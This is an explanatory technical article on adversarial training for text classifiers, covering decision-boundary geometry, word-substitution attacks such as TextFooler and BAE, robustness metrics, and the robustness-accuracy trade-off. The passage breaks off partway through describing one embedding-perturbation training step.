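# Adversarial training for text classifiers: how it moves the decision boundary, and what it gains and costs

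## Text classifiers, decision boundaries and small edits that change the label

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sports, business or science for a news item. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they do well on ordinary test texts. But an attacker can often change the label by swapping a few words for near-synonyms, even though a human reader would still give the original one. Researchers call such an altered text an adversarial example.

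Adversarial training is the defence that most researchers have tried, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). The developer alters training inputs to raise the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong its predictions are), keeps the original labels, and trains the model on the altered inputs. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into one region per label. According to the usual explanation, adversarial training helps by moving the decision boundaries between these regions away from ordinary texts, so that small edits no longer push a text across them.

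### From a review to a label

Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked the positive review "This film offers many delights and surprises" in *BAE* (2020). To label this review, a classifier first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or, for rare words, pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the token in the model. In the film-review model from *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), each embedding has 256 numbers, so the seven words become 1,792 numbers. Further layers combine these into a single vector, the hidden representation *h*. A final linear layer computes a score for each class by multiplying *h* by that class's weights *w* and adding a constant *b*. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

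Suppose the review scores 2.1 for positive and 0.4 for negative. The gap of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.85 for positive. If the gap shrank to zero, the two classes would tie, and the review would lie on the decision boundary, which *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines as the set of inputs for which at least two classes share the highest probability. Among hidden representations the boundary between two classes is flat, because the last layer is linear. The margin, the distance from *h* to the boundary, is then easy to compute:

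margin = [(w₊ − w₋)·h + (b₊ − b₋)] / ‖w₊ − w₋‖

The numerator is the score gap, 1.7, so if the denominator is 3.4, the review's margin is 1.7 / 3.4 = 0.5. With more than two classes, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes the smallest such value over all the wrong classes. Confidence can rise without the margin changing. Doubling all the weights and constants in the last layer would double the gap to 3.4 and raise the probability to 0.97, but the margin would still be 0.5 because the denominator would double too.

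An attacker, however, changes words, not hidden representations, and the layers in between can turn a small change into a large one. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) restates the standard result that if the score gap can change by at most L for each unit of movement in the input, no movement shorter than the gap divided by L can reach the boundary. With a gap of 1.7 and an L of 10, the safe distance is 0.17. Training can therefore protect a text by widening the gap or lowering L. Scaling up the last layer doesn't help, because it raises both in the same proportion.

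A decision boundary is sensitive when it runs so close to ordinary inputs that a small edit can move one across it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier made by taking a version of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, and training it further on film reviews. The classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive.

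### Two kinds of region

A less sensitive decision boundary leaves a larger robust region, the set of altered versions of a text that the classifier still labels correctly. The region's size also depends on which alterations count, and researchers have measured it in two very different spaces.

The embedding space is more convenient mathematically, because the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small movement increases the loss most. If the review's seven vectors are stacked into a table X, and δ is a perturbation of the same shape, the region to protect contains every X + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This region is a ball whose radius ε is the perturbation budget. But almost no point in the ball corresponds to actual text. The vocabulary is a finite list of points in 256 dimensions, and a point midway between "film" and "movie" stands for neither word. Miyato and colleagues noted that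 their perturbed embeddings do not map to any word, so they proposed their method only as a way to make the classifier generalise better, not as a defence against attackers.

The alternative is to work with words directly. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues list the permitted substitutes for each word, including the word itself, and take every sentence that these choices can produce. The model is robust at a text if it labels all of these sentences correctly. Recent work such as *S-GBT* (2026) still defines the set this way.

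The set is finite but grows very fast. If *m* words have *n* substitutes each, every position has n + 1 choices, including the original word, and the set holds (n+1)^m sentences. In the example review, if "film" can become "movie" or "flick", "offers" can become "delivers" or "provides", and "delights" can become "pleasures" or "joys", there are 3³ = 27 sentences: the original, 6 with one change, 12 with two and 8 with three. An attacker who may change only one word has 6 rewrites to try instead of 26, so a cap on the number of changed words, as in *SAFER* (2020), makes a large difference. With eight substitutes for each of the seven words, there are 9⁷, or 4,782,969, sentences.

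Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word and filtered out those that a language model found implausible in context. In IMDB, a widely used set of long film reviews, the median review still had 10³¹ permitted versions, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. Checking every version of the median review at a million per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to prove a bound that covers all the permitted versions.

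The ball and the set of rewrites only partly overlap. Suppose each synonym lies at distance 1 from the word it replaces. Swapping *k* words then moves the stacked embeddings by √k. A ball of radius 1.5 contains the rewrites with one or two swaps, at distances 1 and 1.41, but not those with three, at 1.73. A ball of radius 0.5 contains only the original sentence. A ball large enough to reach all the synonyms may also include opposites, because embeddings learned from ordinary text can put opposites close together when they describe the same nouns. Miyato and colleagues, for example, found "bad" among the nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline model.

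So a classifier can be stable throughout a ball and still fail on a permitted rewrite outside it. It can also handle every permitted rewrite correctly but fail at points in the ball that don't correspond to any text. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore keeps the space of texts discrete and treats continuous directions as local approximations to paraphrase. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes attacks on a text's feature vector as "only very crude proxies" for real rewording. Training on the ball may still help against rewrites, but whether it does has to be tested empirically because the geometry alone can't settle it.

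### How word-substitution attacks work

Since nobody can try 10³¹ rewrites, attackers search greedily. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces a typical attack, TextFooler. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If deleting "delights" lowered that probability from 0.85 to 0.60 for the example review, and deleting "film" lowered it only to 0.84, the attack would change "delights" first.

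The attack then collects up to 50 candidate substitutes for that word. It drops any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate model that compares sentence meanings. If any remaining candidates change the label, the attack picks the one of those closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label and moves to the next word. The attacker needs only the classifier's output scores, which is called black-box access. A white-box attacker can also see the classifier's parameters and use its gradients.

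On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words, chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The boundary was evidently close to most of these reviews in a few directions and much further away in others, which is a reason to be wary of any single number for the size of a robust region.

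Four attacks recur throughout the literature:

- TextFooler takes its substitutes from a fixed space of word vectors built to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart, without regard to the surrounding sentence.
- TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues presented in *TextBugger* (2018), mixes misspellings such as "fo0lish" with word substitutes.
- BAE hides a word, or opens a gap beside it, and has BERT fill the blank, so it can insert words as well as replace them.
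- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, gives BERT the sentence with the word still visible, so that the suggestions reflect the word's own meaning as well as its context.

These differences are visible in the attacks' output against a BERT classifier. TextFooler turned the example review into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE, restricted to replacing words, produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". The classifier labeled both versions negative. TextFooler's version is barely intelligible, whereas BAE's reads naturally, though "enough" is fainter praise than the original "many".

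A substitute word can fit the sentence and still reverse its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well propose "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE relies on the sentence-similarity check to catch such cases, and BERT-Attack removes antonyms with a dictionary when the task is sentiment. If a reversal gets past these checks, the classifier is right to change its label, and the attacker hasn't found an error. The attacks are still in regular use. *destroR* (2025) describes TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines, and *WADBERT* (2026) applies them, along with BERT-Attack, to a detector of malicious web requests.

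### Three measures, and why they resist comparison

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack changes. Attackers normally leave out texts the classifier already gets wrong.

*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of the open-source attack library TextAttack, gives an example. A classifier labelled 157 of 200 film-review snippets correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack changed the label on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 correct, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

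Because the attack success rate depends on clean accuracy, on its own it can make a weak classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose two models both keep 38% accuracy under attack, but one starts from a clean accuracy of 95% and the other from 80%. The attack succeeds on 60% of the texts it tries against the first model and 52.5% against the second. The second model looks harder to attack only because it classified fewer texts correctly before the attack.

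A larger difficulty is that accuracy under attack depends on the limits set for the attack as well as on the classifier. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search procedure but tightened its limits, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, the attack's success rate dropped from 85.0% to 13.9%, with no change to the classifier. When they removed the word-similarity limit and kept the other two, the rate went back up to 87.1%.

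They chose the stricter limits to match human judgement. When asked whether the rewritten IMDB reviews kept their meaning, people gave an average score of 3.41 out of 5 under the original limits and 4.06 under the new ones. Jin and colleagues had reported a better result, with people giving the original and the rewrite the same label in 92% of a sample of film reviews. Garg and Ramakrishnan's results fall in between. On three datasets, annotators identified the intended sentiment in 79% to 83% of TextFooler's rewrites, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals. Some of the attack's apparent successes therefore probably come from changing the text's meaning, but the film/films example, which came from the strict version, shows that the classifier still makes real errors.

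Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Jin and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on a collection of short film reviews is 11.5% under the TextFooler attack, while Garg and Ramakrishnan report 30.7% for the same attack on the same collection. Each team trained its own classifier and ran its own version of the test, so the difference does not show which BERT was more robust. Attacks are just as hard to rank. When Morris and colleagues ran the searches from TextFooler and an earlier genetic-algorithm attack under identical limits, the genetic search succeeded more often, although TextFooler had previously seemed stronger. The genetic search also needed over 40 times as many queries to the model. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the success rate "fundamentally flawed" as a sole measure because it does not reflect the quality of the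 rewrites. A fair comparison of defences needs one fixed set of limits for all of them, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out to provide in *Searching for an Effective Defender*.

Even under fixed limits, accuracy under attack tends to overestimate a classifier's robustness. A failed attack means only that one search found no rewrite that changes the label, and a better search of the 10³¹ candidates might have found one.

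### Robust regions and robust features

A classifier's robust region around an input is the set of nearby versions of that input that it still labels correctly, while a robust feature is a pattern in the data. The claim in some papers and tutorials that adversarial training enlarges a model's "robust feature space" conflates the two.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defines useful, robust and non-robust features. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, and labels *y* are +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data, so that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an adversary makes the permitted change to each input that lowers y·f(x) most. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust. It predicts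 well on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can use it to mislead the classifier.

Swapping synonyms in a film review would presumably preserve its overall praise for the film, but could remove a particular adjective, even one that predicts the label well. A robust feature is robust on average over a dataset, which doesn't guarantee that it holds for any single review, and a classifier may put little weight on it. Some failures also don't come from relying on a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for inputs that fool one particular set of learned weights without exploiting any predictive pattern in the data.

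## 2014 to 2019: how training on worst-case inputs moves a boundary

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss and change every pixel slightly. Researchers working on text later adopted the algorithms and the idea that training moves the boundary away from the data. With images, researchers could check this idea by measuring distances to the boundary.

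### The objective and two ways to approximate it

Ordinary training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example's loss with the highest loss that any permitted change could cause:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

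Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. E is the average over the data, and δ and ε are again the perturbation and its budget. The inner maximum represents an attacker searching for the worst permitted change to an input, and the outer minimum represents a developer searching for parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. If the loss is low enough at the true maximum, no permitted change can alter the predicted label.

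Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises with that pixel's value. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The budget limits the change to each pixel separately, which is called a max-norm limit.

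On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of images under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, computing new perturbations as the model changed. Its error rate under attack was 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The noise did little to help because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction rarely lines up with the one that most increases the loss.

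Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The index t counts the steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. The search starts from a random point in the region. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current model, computes the loss on the altered images, and updates the parameters to reduce it.

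PGD could stop at a harmless local maximum and miss a far worse one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based searches would rarely find a worse point, though an isolated one could still exist.

When the budget was large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no resistance to the multi-step PGD attack. With PGD training, the MNIST network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack against it, at ε = 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, a network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

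### A boundary that rotates

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution, which shows how the training moves the boundary. Let the score be w·x and the label its sign, with y equal to +1 or −1. The product y·w·x is then positive when the classifier is right. After a perturbation it becomes

y·w·(x + δ) = y·w·x + y·w·δ

Suppose the budget limits the ordinary (L2) length of δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term cannot fall below −‖w‖‖δ‖, and so cannot fall below −ε‖w‖. The perturbation δ = −ε·y·w/‖w‖, which points straight at the boundary, reaches that limit. The worst-case score is therefore

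y·w·x − ε‖w‖

The label holds as long as this is positive, which means as long as the margin, y·w·x/‖w‖, exceeds ε.

Take a positive text that a model represents by two numbers, x = (1, 0.25). Call them the strong feature and the weak feature. Two classifiers with weights of the same length, √17 or about 4.12, treat the text very differently:

| Weights w | Score | Distance to boundary | Worst score at ε = 0.6 |
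|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 2.00 | 0.485 | −0.47 |
| (4, 1) | 4.25 | 1.031 | 1.78 |

Both classifiers label the original text correctly. With weights (1, 4), the worst perturbation moves the text to about (0.85, −0.33) and flips the label. Most of the movement is in the weak feature, because its larger weight means that changing it affects the score more. With weights (4, 1), the worst perturbation doesn't flip the label. The boundary is the line perpendicular to w, so changing the weights from (1, 4) to (4, 1) rotates it by about 62 degrees and makes the classifier rely less on the weak feature.

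A single training step starts this rotation. With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·w·x)), gradient descent on a positive example adds a multiple of that example to w. At a step size of 1, ordinary training on (1, 0.25) changes the weights from (1, 4) to (1.12, 4.03), and the example's distance from the boundary grows from 0.485 to 0.509. Adversarial training uses the perturbed example (0.85, −0.33) instead. Because the weak feature is now negative, the step lowers its weight, and the weights become (1.53, 3.80). The original example's distance grows to 0.605, just enough for it to still be classified correctly after a perturbation of 0.6.

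Under the max norm, the worst-case drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why small changes can flip the label when inputs have many dimensions. With n weights of average size m, the score can drop by εmn, so even a small ε can cause a large drop if n is large. The film review in the previous section had a score gap of 1.7 and 1,792 numbers in its embeddings. If the gap depended linearly on those numbers, with weights of average size 0.1, changing each number by only 0.01 could lower the gap by 1.79 and flip the label. In one experiment, a logistic classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

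The penalty ε‖w‖ resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the loss function, so its effect fades once an example is safely beyond the attacker's reach. Adversarial training therefore concentrates on examples near the boundary, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights no matter where the examples are.

### What changes in a deep network

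Moving a boundary away from one text can bring it closer to another. A second positive text at (0.25, 1) lies 1.031 from the boundary when the weights are (1, 4). Changing the weights to (4, 1), which protected the original text, cuts that distance to 0.485 and exposes the second text. Weights of (1, 1) put both texts at a distance of 0.884, so both are still classified correctly under attack. With thousands of texts, there may be no straight line that protects them all.

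A deep network can bend its boundary instead. Mądry and colleagues point out that a straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the small regions around them. Separating the regions then requires a more complicated curve, which takes a larger network. Some of the small networks they trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training. The adversarial loss fell as they made the networks larger.

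The worst-case inputs also change during training. In the linear example, the most damaging direction depended only on w, but in a deep network it varies from input to input, and every update to the parameters can change it. A step that helps against the current worst cases might therefore fail to lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, gives some assurance that the step will lower it if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, because their loss has sharp bends and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

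Adversarial training does not always settle on a fixed boundary. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues analysed a linear classifier that the developer refits completely after each attack. Suppose a weak feature averages 0.25 for the positive class and −0.25 for the negative, and the attacker can shift it by 0.6. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the positive average to −0.35, so the refitted classifier cannot give it a positive weight. If the weight is then negative, the next attack moves the average to 0.85 and the sign flips back. When the data contain enough such features, the weights never settle.

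In an experiment on artificial data, alternating training of this kind produced perfect clean accuracy and no robustness. When Balcan and colleagues instead put the exact worst-case formula into the loss, the classifier was guaranteed in theory to ignore the weak features. Practical adversarial training takes small steps and doesn't refit the model each time, so the swings may be milder. Still, a model can fit the latest batch of adversarial examples without moving its boundary to a safe distance from the data.

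### Distances measured in image networks

To see how the boundary moves during training, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the distance from each of 1,000 images to the boundary, called the margin, after every pass through the training data. They used DeepFool, an attack that approximates the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the total movement is the estimated margin. This estimate can be too large but not too small, because DeepFool may miss a shorter route to the boundary.

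Under ordinary training, the average distance jumped after the first pass and then declined while test accuracy was still improving. The pattern was the same for training and test images, so the decline doesn't look like simple overfitting, in which a network fits its training data at the expense of new data.

Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half the images in each batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average distance to the boundary still fell slightly during training but stayed much higher than with ordinary training. On MNIST it rose, and by the end the average L2 distance was nearly twice that of the ordinary network. The PGD attack had limited the change to each pixel, not the L2 length, so the protection carried over to a measure the training hadn't used. These were small networks on easy tasks, but the result is direct evidence that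 the boundary moved away from the images on average.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from some images and towards others, which the average distance does not show. Images that the network misclassified lay much closer to the boundary than the others, and their distance kept shrinking under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards these images to bring them onto the correct side, in which case the shrinking distance may be progress.

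The distance to the boundary also depends heavily on direction. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on artificial inputs of 100 numbers in which a single direction carried the label. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction, 12.4 when the search could use only the other 99, and 27.9 in a random three-dimensional slice. Random changes would have made this network look very robust. Similarly, BERT withstood random word swaps better than the ones TextFooler chose.

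The same team found that small shifts in the training data can reshape a boundary. They built another artificial dataset that a network could separate with either a straight cut in one direction or an alternating pattern in another. When the classes were less than 0.2 from the straight cut, the network used only the alternating pattern. When that distance reached about 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight cut.

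Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, replaced 100 of the training images with adversarial versions, and continued training. The boundary moved far back from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack. It changed much less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. A robust region can evidently grow around the examples used in training without growing nearly as much elsewhere.

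Full adversarial training had a less predictable effect. The perturbations used on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely coarse patterns, yet the distance to the boundary grew most in the directions of fine detail. The network had stopped relying on some fine-detail patterns. A model's robust region therefore doesn't necessarily grow most in the directions used in training, and finding out which changes the model resists requires testing several kinds.

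### Separating robust from non-robust features

If decision boundaries lie close to images because networks rely on fragile patterns, then changing the patterns in the training data should change how robust an ordinarily trained network is. Ilyas and colleagues, whose definitions of robust and non-robust features appear in the previous section, tested this prediction in two ways.

Ilyas et al. (2019) took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the network's final hidden representation of it matched that of the training image. The adjusted image should keep mainly the training image's patterns that the robust network uses, because its other patterns come from the starting image, which was chosen without regard to the label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. It classified the original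 test images well and resisted attacks, though its training included no adversarial examples. When they made the images using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

The other experiment kept only the fragile patterns. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random class, made a tiny change that caused an ordinary network to predict that class, and relabelled the image as that class. A person might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". A network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of the untouched CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

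Fragile patterns are therefore real evidence about the label, and nothing in ordinary training discourages a model from using them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment may come from robust features leaking into the altered images.

They also worked out how robust training changes a linear boundary when each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its average, +μ or −μ. Without robust training, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ, where the covariance Σ describes the spread of the features. If the features vary independently, each weight is the feature's average divided by its variance. For example, if μ is (1, 0.25) and the variances are 1 and 1/16, the best weights are (1, 4), which give the fragile classifier from the worked example. The weak feature gets a large weight because it hardly varies.

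Robust training leaves μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. The formula holds for budgets below a certain threshold. Its effect is to treat every feature as noisier than it is, with the largest relative increase for the steadiest. For each unit of weight on the strong feature, the weak feature gets 4 units under ordinary training, about 1.4 when λ is 10, and about 0.5 when λ is 1. If the identity term dominated completely, it would get 0.25, which is the ratio in the robust weights (4, 1).

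### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In this example, greater robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. With bell-shaped clouds, the weights (1, 4) classify about 92% of ordinary inputs correctly, but only 37% after the worst L2 perturbation of size 0.6. For the weights (4, 1), the figures are 86% and 67%. These weights are less accurate on ordinary inputs because they rely less on the weak feature, which carries useful information.

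Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for data with a particular structure, a conflict between robustness and accuracy can be unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, which equals the correct label with probability p, say 95%. It also has a large number d of weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and an average of η for one class and −η for the other. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each is almost useless alone, but their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, where ε is at least 2η. In this example, a change of 0.06 is enough to make all the weak features look as if they came from the other class, but it barely moves the strong feature.

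After this attack, a positive input usually has a strong feature that still points to positive and weak features that look negative. This makes it indistinguishable from the 5% of unattacked negative inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most 1% of all inputs, or a fifth of that 5%, so it must call at least four-fifths of these inputs negative. It will therefore misclassify at least four-fifths of the attacked positives that look the same. The attacked inputs whose strong feature is right make up 95% of the total, so accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the clean error rate is e and the strong feature is right with probability p, accuracy under attack cannot exceed e·p/(1 − p).

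More data can't remove this limit, because it holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But the limit depends on three assumptions: no robust feature is fully reliable, many weak features together are more reliable, and the attacker can reverse all the weak features at once. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew.

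*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) implies that some inputs this attack produces aren't proper adversarial examples, by the paper's definition. If the strong feature of a positive input wrongly points to negative, then once the attacker has reversed the weak features, all the evidence points to negative and a negative label is more probable. The objection matters for text because an edit that replaces all the evidence for a label may also change what the text means.

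Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem into two kinds of error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. The paper's example of a conflict between natural and robust error uses inputs on a line from 0 to 1, with the two classes alternating in strips of width ε. The most accurate classifier makes no natural errors, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. The example assumes that the classes lie as close together as the attacker can reach.

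The training method that came out of this analysis, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the original input and f(x′) is its prediction for the perturbed one. The left-hand term rewards correct labels on clean inputs. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the two predictions, whether or not the original prediction was correct, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

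On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β to 5 brought these to 50.6% and 81.7%, a larger loss of clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point over the whole range of β. With a larger CIFAR-10 network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% under attack and 84.9% clean, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for the training method of Mądry and colleagues. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy therefore depends on both the task and the algorithm.

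Researchers can measure whether real classes lie close enough together to force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class in four datasets. The smallest distance between training images in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, and the usual attack budget is 0.031. The smallest distance in the other three datasets was also more than twice the budget, after they excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

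They then proved that if all inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change of size up to r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, which works because changing an input by r or less cannot bring it closer to another class than to its own.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it, and it assumes that unseen images are as well separated as those in the datasets. The robust networks that Yang and colleagues tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap and improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for some methods. They conclude that the conflict in image classifiers comes from current training methods, not from the data. This is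 a strong argument against the claim that the conflict is inevitable for these images, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues still holds for data that fit its assumptions.

Text may not fit either picture neatly, because whether its classes are well separated depends on which edits the attacker can make. Two reviews with opposite labels can differ by a single word, such as "good" and "bad", so the classes aren't well separated if distance means the number of changed words. They may still be separated if the attacker can use only true synonyms. Measuring the drawbacks of adversarial training for text classifiers therefore requires experiments on text.

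### Measuring the same thing in text

All the distances above were measured on image networks or artificial data. For text classifiers, accuracy under attack is a more familiar measure. It is only indirect evidence about distance to the boundary, because accuracy can also rise when the attack's search becomes less effective.

The margin formula in the previous section covers only the last hidden layer. For embeddings, a gradient search such as PGD or DeepFool can estimate the distance to the boundary, much as it does for pixels. But embeddings, unlike pixel values, have no fixed scale, which complicates the estimate. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of image networks, the networks whose hidden values had no upper limit learned much larger values, which made a perturbation of fixed size matter less.

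The same could happen to word vectors. If a model doubled all its embeddings and halved the weights applied to them, every text would lie twice as far from the boundary, but every synonym would also lie twice as far from the word it replaces, so each rewrite would be as likely to change the label as before. A fair measurement would compare the distance to the boundary with the distance between a word and its permitted substitutes, before and after adversarial training.

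## From 2016: perturbing word vectors, and the gain in ordinary accuracy

FGSM and PGD can't change a word by a tiny amount, because there is no word 1% of the way from "film" to "movie". In 2016 Miyato and colleagues therefore perturbed the words' embeddings, which can be moved a small step along the gradient, as pixel values can.

Perturbing embeddings also avoids a search over sentences. A developer who trained on TextFooler's rewrites would have to repeat its word-by-word search whenever the model changed. With embeddings, one gradient calculation is enough to find the perturbation for every word in the text.

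### Keeping the embeddings to scale

To stop the model from making perturbations harmless by enlarging its embeddings, Miyato and colleagues replaced each embedding v with a rescaled version:

v̄ = (v − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) and Var(v) are the average and variance of each of the 256 coordinates over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by how often it occurs in the training texts. After normalization, every coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a typical embedding has a length of √256, or 16, and doubling all the original embeddings doesn't change the normalized ones.

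The fixed scale of the embeddings lets us calculate how small the perturbations were. The average IMDB review has 239 words, so its stacked embeddings have a length of about √(239 × 256), or 247. A perturbation of length ε = 5, which worked very well in the experiments, is 2% of that. In the ordinarily trained model, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of 0.244 (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors). For two vectors of length 16, this is a straight-line distance of about 11. A ball of radius 5 around a review therefore probably contains no other text, not even the same review with one word replaced by a synonym.

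### One training step

Later methods differ in their details, but most follow the same sequence. For the review "This film offers many delights and surprises", with the label positive, one step goes like this:

1. Look up the seven embeddings, stack them into the table X, and draw a small random perturbation δ of the same shape.
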